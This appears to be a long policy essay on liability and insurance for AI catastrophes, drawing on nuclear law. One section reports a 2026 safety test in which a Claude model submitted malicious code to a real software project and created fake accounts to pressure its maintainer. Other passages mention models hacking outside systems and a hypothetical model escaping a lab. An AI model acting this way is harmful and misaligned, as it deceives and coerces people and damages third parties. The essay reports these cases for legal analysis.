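Around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The new owners lost revenue whenever a reactor was out of service and could not pass the loss on to customers, so they had a stronger reason to prevent problems that could shut one down. All the reactors had the same liability cap throughout, so the study is evidence that operators' own losses matter for safety, but it cannot show whether the cap does.

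Japan shows that removing the cap is not enough to make reactor operators careful. TEPCO's managers put off building tsunami defences even though the company's liability was unlimited. This suggests that unlimited liability has little influence on managers who consider an accident too unlikely to plan for, though one company's decision can't show whether a cap would have made it even less careful.

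A better test would follow similar plants as one country changed its cap. Britain has raised its cap every year since 2022, so researchers could study plants there. Major releases are too rare to use as a measure, so they would have to use unplanned shutdowns, equipment failures or workers' radiation doses. Operators already have their own reasons to reduce most of these, so a cap is more likely to affect spending on filters, emergency planning and other protection for the neighbours, which hardly shows up in a plant's operating record until there is an accident.

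## Proposals to make AI developers liable for catastrophes

Nobody has measured how a liability cap affects reactor safety, so people who want similar rules for AI have to argue mostly from theory. Nuclear law makes a reactor's operator liable and protects the companies that designed and supplied the reactor. The main AI proposals instead put liability on the company that designed the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and some protect the businesses that run it.

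The argument for the switch is reasonable. A utility employs engineers who know its plant in detail, whereas a hospital using an AI model can't see how the developer trained it. Trout cites research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses using their models, especially as the models become more autonomous.

### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

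Trout's 2024 proposal follows nuclear law most closely. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout leaves the exact trigger open, but suggests that it could depend on the cost of the damage, the type of technical failure or the kind of threat, such as a biological weapon. A vague trigger could cause trouble. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did not meet a similar trigger in the Price-Anderson Act, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

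One argument for compulsory insurance is that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. A developer can ignore a small chance of a huge lawsuit, but it has to pay this year's premium whatever it believes about the risk.

Trout's reasons for the cap are less convincing. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one, but the law can require a fixed amount of insurance and leave the developer liable for the rest, as Germany did with its reactors. He also argues that AI's benefits to the public justify keeping premiums affordable. A cap is a poor way to reward those benefits, because it is worth most to the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe.

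### A bill with no cap

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* sets no cap on the damages that victims can claim. This model bill, which the nonprofit wrote for state legislatures, makes developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes one of four things:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
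- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries from separate events count together if they happen within twelve months. A state's attorney general can seek civil penalties in addition to damages, but the bill limits these penalties to $5 million per violation, except in infrastructure cases.

These thresholds are clearer than Trout's trigger, but a small difference in damage can change which rules apply. If an AI system destroyed $1.1 billion of property, the victims could recover without proving fault, while at $900 million they would have to rely on ordinary law. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when they can't get the evidence held in a developer's labs. Lawmakers dropped proof of fault for nuclear accidents for much the same reason, but they did it for small accidents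 too.

The bill would make every frontier developer that contributed to the model jointly and severally liable. Suppose a developer with $10 billion modifies a model from a company worth $3 trillion, and the modified model causes $500 billion of damage. Victims could collect everything from the larger company, which could then try to recover a share from the smaller one but would get at most $10 billion. Large developers would therefore have a strong reason to control who modifies their models. Some would probably stop publishing their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because publishing them gives up that control and developers would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years afterwards.

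The bill does not make liability exclusive in the nuclear sense. It exempts users, cloud companies and most businesses that deploy a model from its rules, but victims could still sue them under other laws. It also requires no insurance and provides no public money, so victims would bear any losses that a bankrupt developer could not cover.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Removing the cap doesn't help when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes this large, and proposes charging developers for them in advance. Besides strict liability, he wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse.

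Suppose that AI systems cause about 100 smaller accidents, each doing $10 million of damage, for every $500 billion catastrophe of the same kind. If courts added $5 billion to the award in each smaller case, developers would on average have paid for the catastrophe as well. This matches Weil's goal in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, which is to make companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

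A developer with $10 billion could pay two of these awards. If there were only ten smaller accidents for each catastrophe, every award would have to be $50 billion, and the developer could not pay one. The approach therefore works best for dangers that come with many warnings. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability does not deal well with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to come with any.

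Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such large punitive awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. The $5 billion award is 500 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Trout also expects courts to estimate the risk inconsistently, which might lead developers to spend more on lawyers than on safety. Estimating the risk seems to be the harder problem, because the right award in the example depends on whether there are ten warnings or a hundred.

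Weil has also called for compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). He gives liability a much larger role than some other legal scholars do. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three researchers who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

### The state as insurer of last resort

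Trout's alternative to punitive damages is a government insurance programme. Developers would have to pay a fee for each large training run, and the government would cover disasters too big for private insurers. Like a Pigouvian tax, the fee would work even for a developer too small to pay for a disaster afterwards.

American reactor owners once paid the government for similar cover, but being more careful did not lower their rate. Trout wants the AI fee to depend on risk, which he would estimate by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and experts are paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by being honest if they expect most others to be honest too, though honest experts can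 still agree on a wrong answer.

Developers would also want to report low risks to keep their fees down. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees.

The AI fee could also repeat the nuclear mistake of not rewarding care. Trout recommends basing it on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee, even if one spent ten times as much on safety. To reward care, the survey would have to assess each developer separately.

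The fees would help fund safety research through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with several backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, but if one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula is meant to solve the problem that every developer benefits from safety research but would prefer the others to pay for it.

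Other writers want the government to pay only after private insurers have paid. Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, and its examples include health care and self-driving cars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also takes the Act as its model and describes it as having a third layer of government money, although the Act promises no such money for large reactors. An AI scheme with guaranteed public funds would therefore be more generous than the Act.

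*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state support could let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses. It reports that few scholars want the state to fund compensation entirely, except where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity. Free public cover would weaken the incentives to prevent harm for a developer that could have paid the damages itself, but would hardly change them for one that would have gone bankrupt anyway. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could require security measures or premiums in return for cover.

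### Better records instead of a payment scheme

*Catastrophic Liability* mainly asks developers to document the risks they find and how they decide to respond. It argues that voluntary safety standards already matter legally, because American courts can find a company negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution even if its whole industry omits it. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although most tugs lacked one. Good records would help victims prove negligence and help careful developers defend themselves.

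Citing the Price-Anderson Act, the paper also suggests that liability caps could encourage developers to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. The Act is weak evidence for this, because American reactor owners follow safety standards to keep their licences, and the cap protects them regardless of how careful they are.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays | Cap | Compulsory insurance | State backstop |
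|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, liability plan | A "critical AI occurrence" | The developer alone | Yes | Yes | Only through the separate plan below |
| Trout, state insurance plan | A disaster too large for insurers | The state, funded by developers' fees | Not set | Yes, from the state | Yes |
| Weil | Harm from AI, with extra damages for near misses | Mainly the developer | No | Yes, rising with the danger | No |
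| Future of Life Institute | Deaths, injuries, disruption or damage above a threshold | All frontier developers behind the model | No | No | No |
| *Catastrophic Liability* | Lack of reasonable care | The careless party | Possibly, as a reward for meeting standards | No | No |

### A $500 billion loss

The effect of a cap depends on how much the developer could pay without one. In his 2025 paper, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion. These figures are from the first half of 2025. Some of the start-ups have grown a great deal since, but the industry still includes companies of very different sizes.

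Suppose an AI system causes $500 billion of damage, about 50 times the cost of the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017. A large developer could raise the full amount by selling assets and new shares, while a smaller one could raise only $10 billion. The capped design in the table limits liability to $200 billion and requires $2 billion of insurance, roughly the minimum Trout proposed in 2025. The uncapped design follows the Future of Life Institute's bill.

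The last row is for a precaution that costs $15 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. These odds are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

| | Large developer, capped | Large developer, uncapped | Smaller developer, capped | Smaller developer, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays | $2 billion | – | $2 billion | – |
| Developer pays | $198 billion | $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
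| Residual loss | $300 billion | $0 | $488 billion | $490 billion |
| Share of damage paid | 40% | 100% | 2.4% | 2% |
| Developer's average yearly saving from the precaution | $9.9 million | $25 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

The precaution is worth $25 million a year to society. The large developer would take it only if its liability were uncapped, and the smaller developer would not take it with or without the cap.

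The large developer might raise less than this after a disaster, because its share price would fall. If it could raise only $400 billion, victims would be left $100 billion short under the uncapped design, but they would still get twice as much as under the cap.

Large AI developers could pay far more in damages than a typical reactor operator. Trout recommended in 2024 that a liability cap be set well above what the company could pay. For Alphabet or Microsoft, that cap would have to be in the trillions of dollars. A cap of $200 billion would protect money that they could otherwise pay to victims.

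By 2025 Trout had come to think, to his surprise, that developers' inability to pay damages was probably not the main distortion in the industry, and he gave more weight to the race for market share. He still supported a high cap on liability. One of his main reasons for a cap was that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, but that no longer applies to the largest developers if they can pay for most catastrophes.

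Trout's state insurance plan would treat the two developers equally. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 a year, an annual fee equal to the expected damage would be $50 million. If taking the precaution halved the fee, both developers would take it. But if the experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the fee could be anywhere from $500 million to $500,000.

### Whether more than $200 billion would add any care

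Trout's 2024 paper argues that a cap much greater than $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only reduce how much AI they build. The figure is offered as an example, with no data or source. The 2025 paper repeats the idea without a number. In it, Trout's gut feeling is that OpenAI's chief executive would not act differently if the company had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident. That is a fair guess about one man, but it doesn't tell us at what level extra liability stops making developers more careful.

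In the standard model, more liability leads a developer to take more care as long as there are more precautions to buy. Suppose doubling a developer's safety spending halves the chance of a catastrophe. The developer's optimal safety spending then rises with the square root of its liability. Raising that liability from $200 billion to $500 billion would increase safety spending by 58% and cut the chance of a catastrophe by 37%.

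Trout would be right if developers ran out of useful precautions well before that, for example because nobody yet knows how to make a model safer. Dubin and Rothwell's model of American reactors partly supports him, because much larger payments hardly sped up safety upgrades in it. But those payments would mostly have been for accidents at other companies' plants, which a company's own upgrades could not prevent. The $200 billion figure is an assumption, so a legislature should not base a cap on it.

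### Whether insurers can price the risk

Ordinary business insurance probably covers most of the small accidents that AI causes today, according to Trout's 2025 paper. These policies almost never cover catastrophes. They nearly always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI itself. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced.

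*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that insurers traditionally look for in a risk, such as random losses and a limit on the largest possible loss. AI catastrophes fit these conditions badly. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so one flaw could hurt all of them at once.

Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few of them would offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the policy limit. He thinks the market would fail for cover much above $500 million. The most insurance that any company can buy appears to be about $20 billion, a tenth of the $200 billion cap, so compulsory insurance can't fill the gap between a small developer's assets and the cap.

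Trout therefore proposes requiring only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for catastrophes that insurers usually exclude. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurance company it owns, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks, because such an insurer would not be an independent check. Developers could instead form a mutual insurer, like the one American utilities own. If they refused, the government could make private insurers share the risk, at a higher price.

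This could change developers' behaviour more than the size of the policy suggests. At an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost about $160 million a year. If the insurer adjusted its price for safety as much as the American nuclear pool did in 1987, the safest developer would pay $80 million a year less than the most dangerous. That is more than three times the $25 million that a large developer with unlimited liability would save by taking the precaution in the example.

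However, the insurer would have to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers can price AI risk in a way that encourages safety. The technology changes quickly, and most of the people who understand it work for the developers.

Trout accepts that this is a serious problem but replies that insurers can test AI systems cheaply, whereas they can't test a reactor meltdown. They can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks basic protections. Even a crude premium based on company size would discourage reckless expansion, though it wouldn't reward care. He also cites nuclear insurers' early estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which he says was far more accurate than the government's estimate of one per 20,000. But the insurers' estimate covered serious incidents in general,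 so it is little evidence of how well they can price the worst ones.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would probably benefit if insurance became compulsory. He discloses this and says he finished the research before joining the company and without its funding. His conclusion that insurers can regulate AI well deserves some extra scrutiny, but his estimates of how little cover is available seem more reliable because they count against his proposal.

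As with reactors, insurance also depends on the underlying liability. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticised a California policy report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

Strict liability might also make insurance more expensive for the public. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would leave potential victims worse off if it raised the cost of their injury insurance by more than the extra safety was worth. This concern seems more relevant to everyday accidents than to catastrophes.

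### The test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says no harm resulted. Anthropic's own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

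If the code had spread and caused a catastrophe, Anthropic would have owed all the compensation under exclusive developer liability, up to the cap, and the institute would have owed nothing. The institute would therefore have had no financial reason to isolate its tests from the internet, though this was probably the cheapest precaution available. If lawmakers had copied nuclear law more literally and made the operator liable, the institute would have paid instead, since it was running the model.

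The reports also give reasons to hold the developer responsible. When the institute repeated the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training. Both parties could have prevented the incident, and a rule that makes only one of them pay weakens the other's incentive to prevent harm.

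If the law allowed recourse by written contract, as nuclear law does, Anthropic could have refused to supply a model without safeguards unless the government institute agreed to share the cost of an accident. The Future of Life Institute's bill would prevent this by voiding any contract that makes someone else cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. The rule is meant to protect small businesses from developers with more bargaining power, but it would also apply to a government body that chose the test conditions. Victims could still sue the government institute for negligence under other laws, though as part of a foreign government it might claim immunity in American courts.

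Exclusive liability could also reduce independent testing. Testers sometimes need a version of a model without its safeguards to find out what it can do. A developer that had to pay for every mistake testers made might refuse to share that version. An exception that made careless testers liable could solve this, but it would bring back some of the arguments over fault that exclusive liability is supposed to avoid.

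### Current law and pending bills

The United States has no special liability regime for AI catastrophes. Victims would mostly rely on state laws on negligence and defective products. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said these laws were flexible enough to deal with AI but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also warned that laws against hacking can be hard to use because they often require proof of intent.

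The hearing came after developers disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, wants developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. He and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill covering civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's approach would let courts divide responsibility in a case like the July test. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the victims of a merely careless developer would still depend on state law.

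A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a broader plan for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. President Trump has resisted new regulation. In September, AI executives signed a statement at the White House saying that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump described the statement as "morally binding".

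Some bills would instead protect developers. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would shield developers from many lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about them. The bill would probably not protect a developer whose model attacked strangers.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Trahan had written a separate draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The draft would ban states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban might block state versions of the Future of Life Institute's bill, which declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

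California already requires large developers to report their safeguards and protects employees who raise concerns. An earlier California bill would have clarified developers' liability for some catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it.

The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* notes. But it has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and they do not cap that liability. Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume this when the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

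The directive covers only losses to individuals, such as injuries, damaged homes and lost personal data. If an AI system shut down a hospital, injured patients could claim compensation, but the hospital could not claim for its lost income. Most claims expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

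## AI losses that liability payments cannot reach

Liability works only if victims can identify who harmed them, find a court that will hear the claim and collect the money. After a reactor accident, the first step is easy because the plant is in one place and everyone knows who runs it. After an AI catastrophe, victims might fail at any of these steps, and raising or removing the developer's cap would not help them.

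### When nobody is left to sue or pay

If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed most of humanity, the courts might not survive, even if many people did. Nobody can sue after human extinction, as Weil observes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Private insurers would run out of money at much smaller losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars would strain them and that anything larger is nearly uninsurable. Governments can pay more, but Trout notes that they are judgment-proof too if the risk is existential.

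Friedman (2025) proposes making all frontier AI companies jointly liable for damages that one of them cannot pay. His summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares this to the American guaranty associations through which insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor. The other companies could then pay the $490 billion that the smaller developer in the earlier example left unpaid, and they would have a reason to watch one another, as reactor owners do. But joint liability would only raise the limit on how much harm can be paid for, not remove it. When a reader suggested sharing liability among everyone involved in an AI system, Weil replied that this would increase the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten.

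*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives an example of a developer that has $5 billion, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns add each programme's cost to the expected loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the catastrophe | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
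| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but the developer would choose the basic one. The negligence rule that Ramakrishnan prefers would partly help. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would buy it, because it would spend $50 million and owe nothing rather than bear a total of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one, because no rule about fault could make it spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million.

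A charge paid in advance could reach these losses. If the developer had to pay an amount equal to the expected harm before training the model, its total cost would match society's in every row of the table, and it would choose the comprehensive programme. The developer could afford the charge, which would be only $200 million.

The charge is hard to set, especially for extinction. The Congressional Budget Office used a figure of $5 million for each death in a reactor accident. At that figure, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $40 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a charge of $40 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance would justify a charge of $40 trillion, which no developer could pay, so it would amount to a ban. A ban might well be the right response to a risk that large, but the decision would depend entirely on an estimate of the probability of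 extinction, which nobody knows how to make.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests using catastrophe bonds for risks that ordinary insurance cannot handle. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest, and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A developer that looked dangerous would have to offer more interest, and the money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. This could work for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars. The bonds can't put a price on extinction risk, because investors have no reason to demand extra interest for losing money in an event that would also kill them.

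Liability can also make a developer more reckless after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a ruinous court award might "gamble for resurrection" before the court decides. If it owned $300 billion and expected to owe $500 billion, it could rush out a dangerous new model in the hope of earning the difference. Its owners would be no worse off if the gamble failed, because the award would have bankrupted the company anyway. A charge on each training run would still restrain the developer, because it would have to pay before starting.

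### When nobody can tell whose model it was

Scientists can trace a radioactive cloud back to a reactor, even if they can't prove which cancers it caused. Harm from an AI model can be harder to trace, because the model is a file that can be copied by anyone who has it. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a hobbyist in another country removes the safeguards, and somebody else trains the modified model to write malicious software. A criminal gang then runs that model on its own computers and uses it to shut down hundreds of hospitals.

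The hospitals might never learn which model the gang used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers can't observe what people do with published weights and that users can strip out any identifying labels. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that a model may also go through many modifications in several countries, and that thousands of text models now exist with their safeguards deliberately disabled. Some of these are probably quite capable, since in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

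Confirmed cases of harm from modified models are rare. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Another possible reason is that modified models have done little serious damage so far. We can't tell which from the confirmed cases, because they would not include harm that nobody can trace.

As Ramakrishnan describes, this gives developers a bad incentive to publish their models' weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs that could help victims prove attackers used it, while one that publishes the weights has no such logs. If victims could prove the source in 80% of cases with logs and 10% without, publishing would cut the developer's expected liability by three-quarters even if it doubled the harm. Under a negligence rule, a jury might decide that publishing was itself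 careless, which gives the developer some reason not to do it.

American courts have dealt before with products that could not be traced to their makers. Some daughters of women who took the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer many years later, when nobody could tell which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let the daughters recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Under the same rule, if three published models could have carried out the $10 billion hospital attack and accounted for 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, their developers would owe $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion.

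Dividing liability by market share was fairer for DES, because the companies sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in how dangerous they are. A developer with half the downloads would pay the most even if it had removed dangerous material from its training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes as a promising way to prevent misuse. A court could adjust the shares for risk, but it would then need the same risk estimates that an official would need to set a charge.

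Another approach is to pursue whoever deployed the modified model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes such deployers liable. That would help patients harmed by a company's modified medical chatbot, but the hospitals would still have to find the gang. The paper also warns against blaming open weights alone, because researchers have removed safeguards from closed models through customisation services sold by developers, although in those cases the developer knows who its customers are.

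If the gang had stolen the model, the developer might still be liable. *Catastrophic Liability* points to the nuclear rule that operators pay for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. Ramakrishnan thinks American negligence law could hold AI developers liable on the same ground. He cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory had a duty to guard its anthrax against theft. Product liability would not apply, since the developer had not sold or distributed the stolen model.

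Weil doubts that developers can keep out hackers working for a government, and he suggests security rules and direct government help. He also describes a hypothetical case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI rushes out a dangerous system in response. A court could not plausibly make Meta pay for the resulting harm, because the connection is too indirect. A rule or charge that applied when Meta published the weights would not require anyone to prove that connection afterwards.

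### When the victims live in another country

Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's published model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a fairly clear claim against the local company. The law is unsettled on whether they can also recover from the American developer, which matters a great deal if the local company is a start-up with little money.

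The patients could sue the developer in their own country and ask an American court to enforce the award, or they could sue in the United States. American judges can send such cases back to the victims' own courts, as they did in 1986 with claims by Indian victims of the Bhopal gas leak. India's government settled with the American company for $470 million three years later. American sailors who sued TEPCO, a Japanese company, in California also had their case sent abroad.

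The nuclear conventions avoid much of this by sending every claim to one country's courts, whose judgments the other members must recognise. An AI treaty could copy the rule, but it could not simply choose the country where the accident happened, because a model trained in California might run in Ireland and damage power grids in forty countries. The developer's home country is a sensible choice because most of the assets are there, though its courts might be reluctant to ruin an important national company. Weil would like a treaty for enforcing foreign court awards, particularly between the United States and China, but he accepts that it may not be feasible.

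Tran considers an international compensation fund, which could pay victims without requiring them to prove fault or find the right defendant. Her closest precedent is the scheme that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF created for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. It covered people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. She does not propose a specific design for AI, and she raises objections to copying the scheme. Public money is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines in an emergency. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and rivalry between the United States and China makes any agreement harder.

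Raising enough money would be difficult too. Ramakrishnan cites a report that large American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. A 1% levy on $700 billion would bring in $7 billion a year, so a fund would need about 71 years to collect $500 billion. It could borrow after a catastrophe, as Japan did after Fukushima, but at 3% the interest alone would be $15 billion a year. The levy could easily cover smaller disasters.

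A levy on spending, like a fee based on computing, would not reward developers for taking care. The fund could correct this by recovering money from careless developers. West Germany gained a similar right when it acquired its farmers' claims against the Soviet operator, but it never used them. A fund would have more reason to sue than West Germany did, because a successful claim would refill it.

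Tran also worries that compulsory contributions as large as the Paris Convention's would exclude poorer countries. The fund could cover them for free, as the revised Paris Convention does for countries with no nuclear installations. A country with no frontier developer has a good case for free cover because it adds little to the risk.

### People who are not yet born

Some harm could continue long after everyone who helped cause it has died. Suppose an AI model helps someone create a virus that settles permanently in wild animals and kills 100,000 people a year for a century. If claims expired after thirty years, as they do for injuries under the revised nuclear treaties, the developer would escape liability for 70% of the deaths, including those of many people born after the deadline.

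Legislatures can abolish the deadline, and the DES cases show that courts will compensate people for injuries they suffered before birth. But neither would much affect a developer's decisions today. A company that expects a 10% annual return on its money would treat a $1 million payment due in 80 years as a cost of about $490 now. At 3%, the cost would be about $94,000. The company would also have to still exist in 80 years and have enough money to pay.

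Damages normally restore victims to the position they would have been in without the wrong. This measure cannot be applied to many people born after a pandemic. The pandemic would change who met whom and when they had children, so these people would never have existed without it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

A representative could claim for future people while the developer still has money. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over logging on behalf of unborn generations. They wanted the government to cancel logging licences, which a court can grant more easily than compensation for people nobody can identify. For the virus, a government could instead claim the cost of vaccinating everyone for the next century, so the developer would face most of the bill at once.

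American nuclear reactor owners used to pay a charge that was partly for future people's benefit. From 1983 they paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards burying their radioactive waste, or about $7 million a year for a reactor producing 7 billion kilowatt-hours. The government stopped charging in 2014, after a court found that it could not justify the fee without a realistic disposal plan. By then it had collected tens of billions of dollars, and the country still has no permanent site for the waste. A charge can make a company consider future harm even if the government wastes the money, but the people the charge is meant to protect need the government to spend the money on them.

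Extinction would prevent future people from existing, so they could never become claimants. The earlier $40 quadrillion figure leaves them out. Whether a charge should include them depends on whether the loss of possible lives counts as a harm, which philosophers dispute.

### When a government owns the developer

Weil warns that liability starts to fail if governments nationalise AI as it becomes more powerful, and that most regulation would have the same problem. Suppose a model escapes from a government laboratory and disables a neighbouring country's power grid. The victims might be unable to collect compensation from that government. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union refused to pay for comparable harm, and foreign victims had no practical way to force it to pay.

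Under sovereign immunity, one country's courts do not normally hear claims against another state. Most countries make an exception for commercial activity, and many make one for injuries on their own territory. A state laboratory that sold chatbot subscriptions could therefore face claims from its customers, but immunity would probably protect one that developed military software.

The territorial exception may not cover harm done over the internet. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim by a Maryland man who said Ethiopia's government had infected his computer with spyware. The court held that the exception applied only if the entire wrong happened in the United States, and Ethiopia had acted partly from abroad. Claims by the victims of the grid failure could be dismissed for the same reason. Even if the victims won, a separate immunity would protect embassies, military equipment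 and much of the state's other property from seizure.

Several governments might run an AI laboratory through an international organisation. Treaties usually give such organisations immunity from lawsuits, partly to stop one member from controlling them through its own courts. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims, and American courts upheld its immunity. The UN later apologised and planned a $400 million programme, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

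Immunity is sometimes limited. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, had no more immunity than a foreign government. The Indian villagers who had sued it over pollution from a power plant still lost, because lower courts decided that most of the conduct they complained about took place in India.

Even an organisation without immunity may have too little money to pay its liabilities. When the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985, it owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled that the member states did not have to pay its debts, though they nevertheless eventually settled for £182.5 million. A joint AI laboratory could likewise be unable to pay the damages a court awarded against it, however rich its members were.

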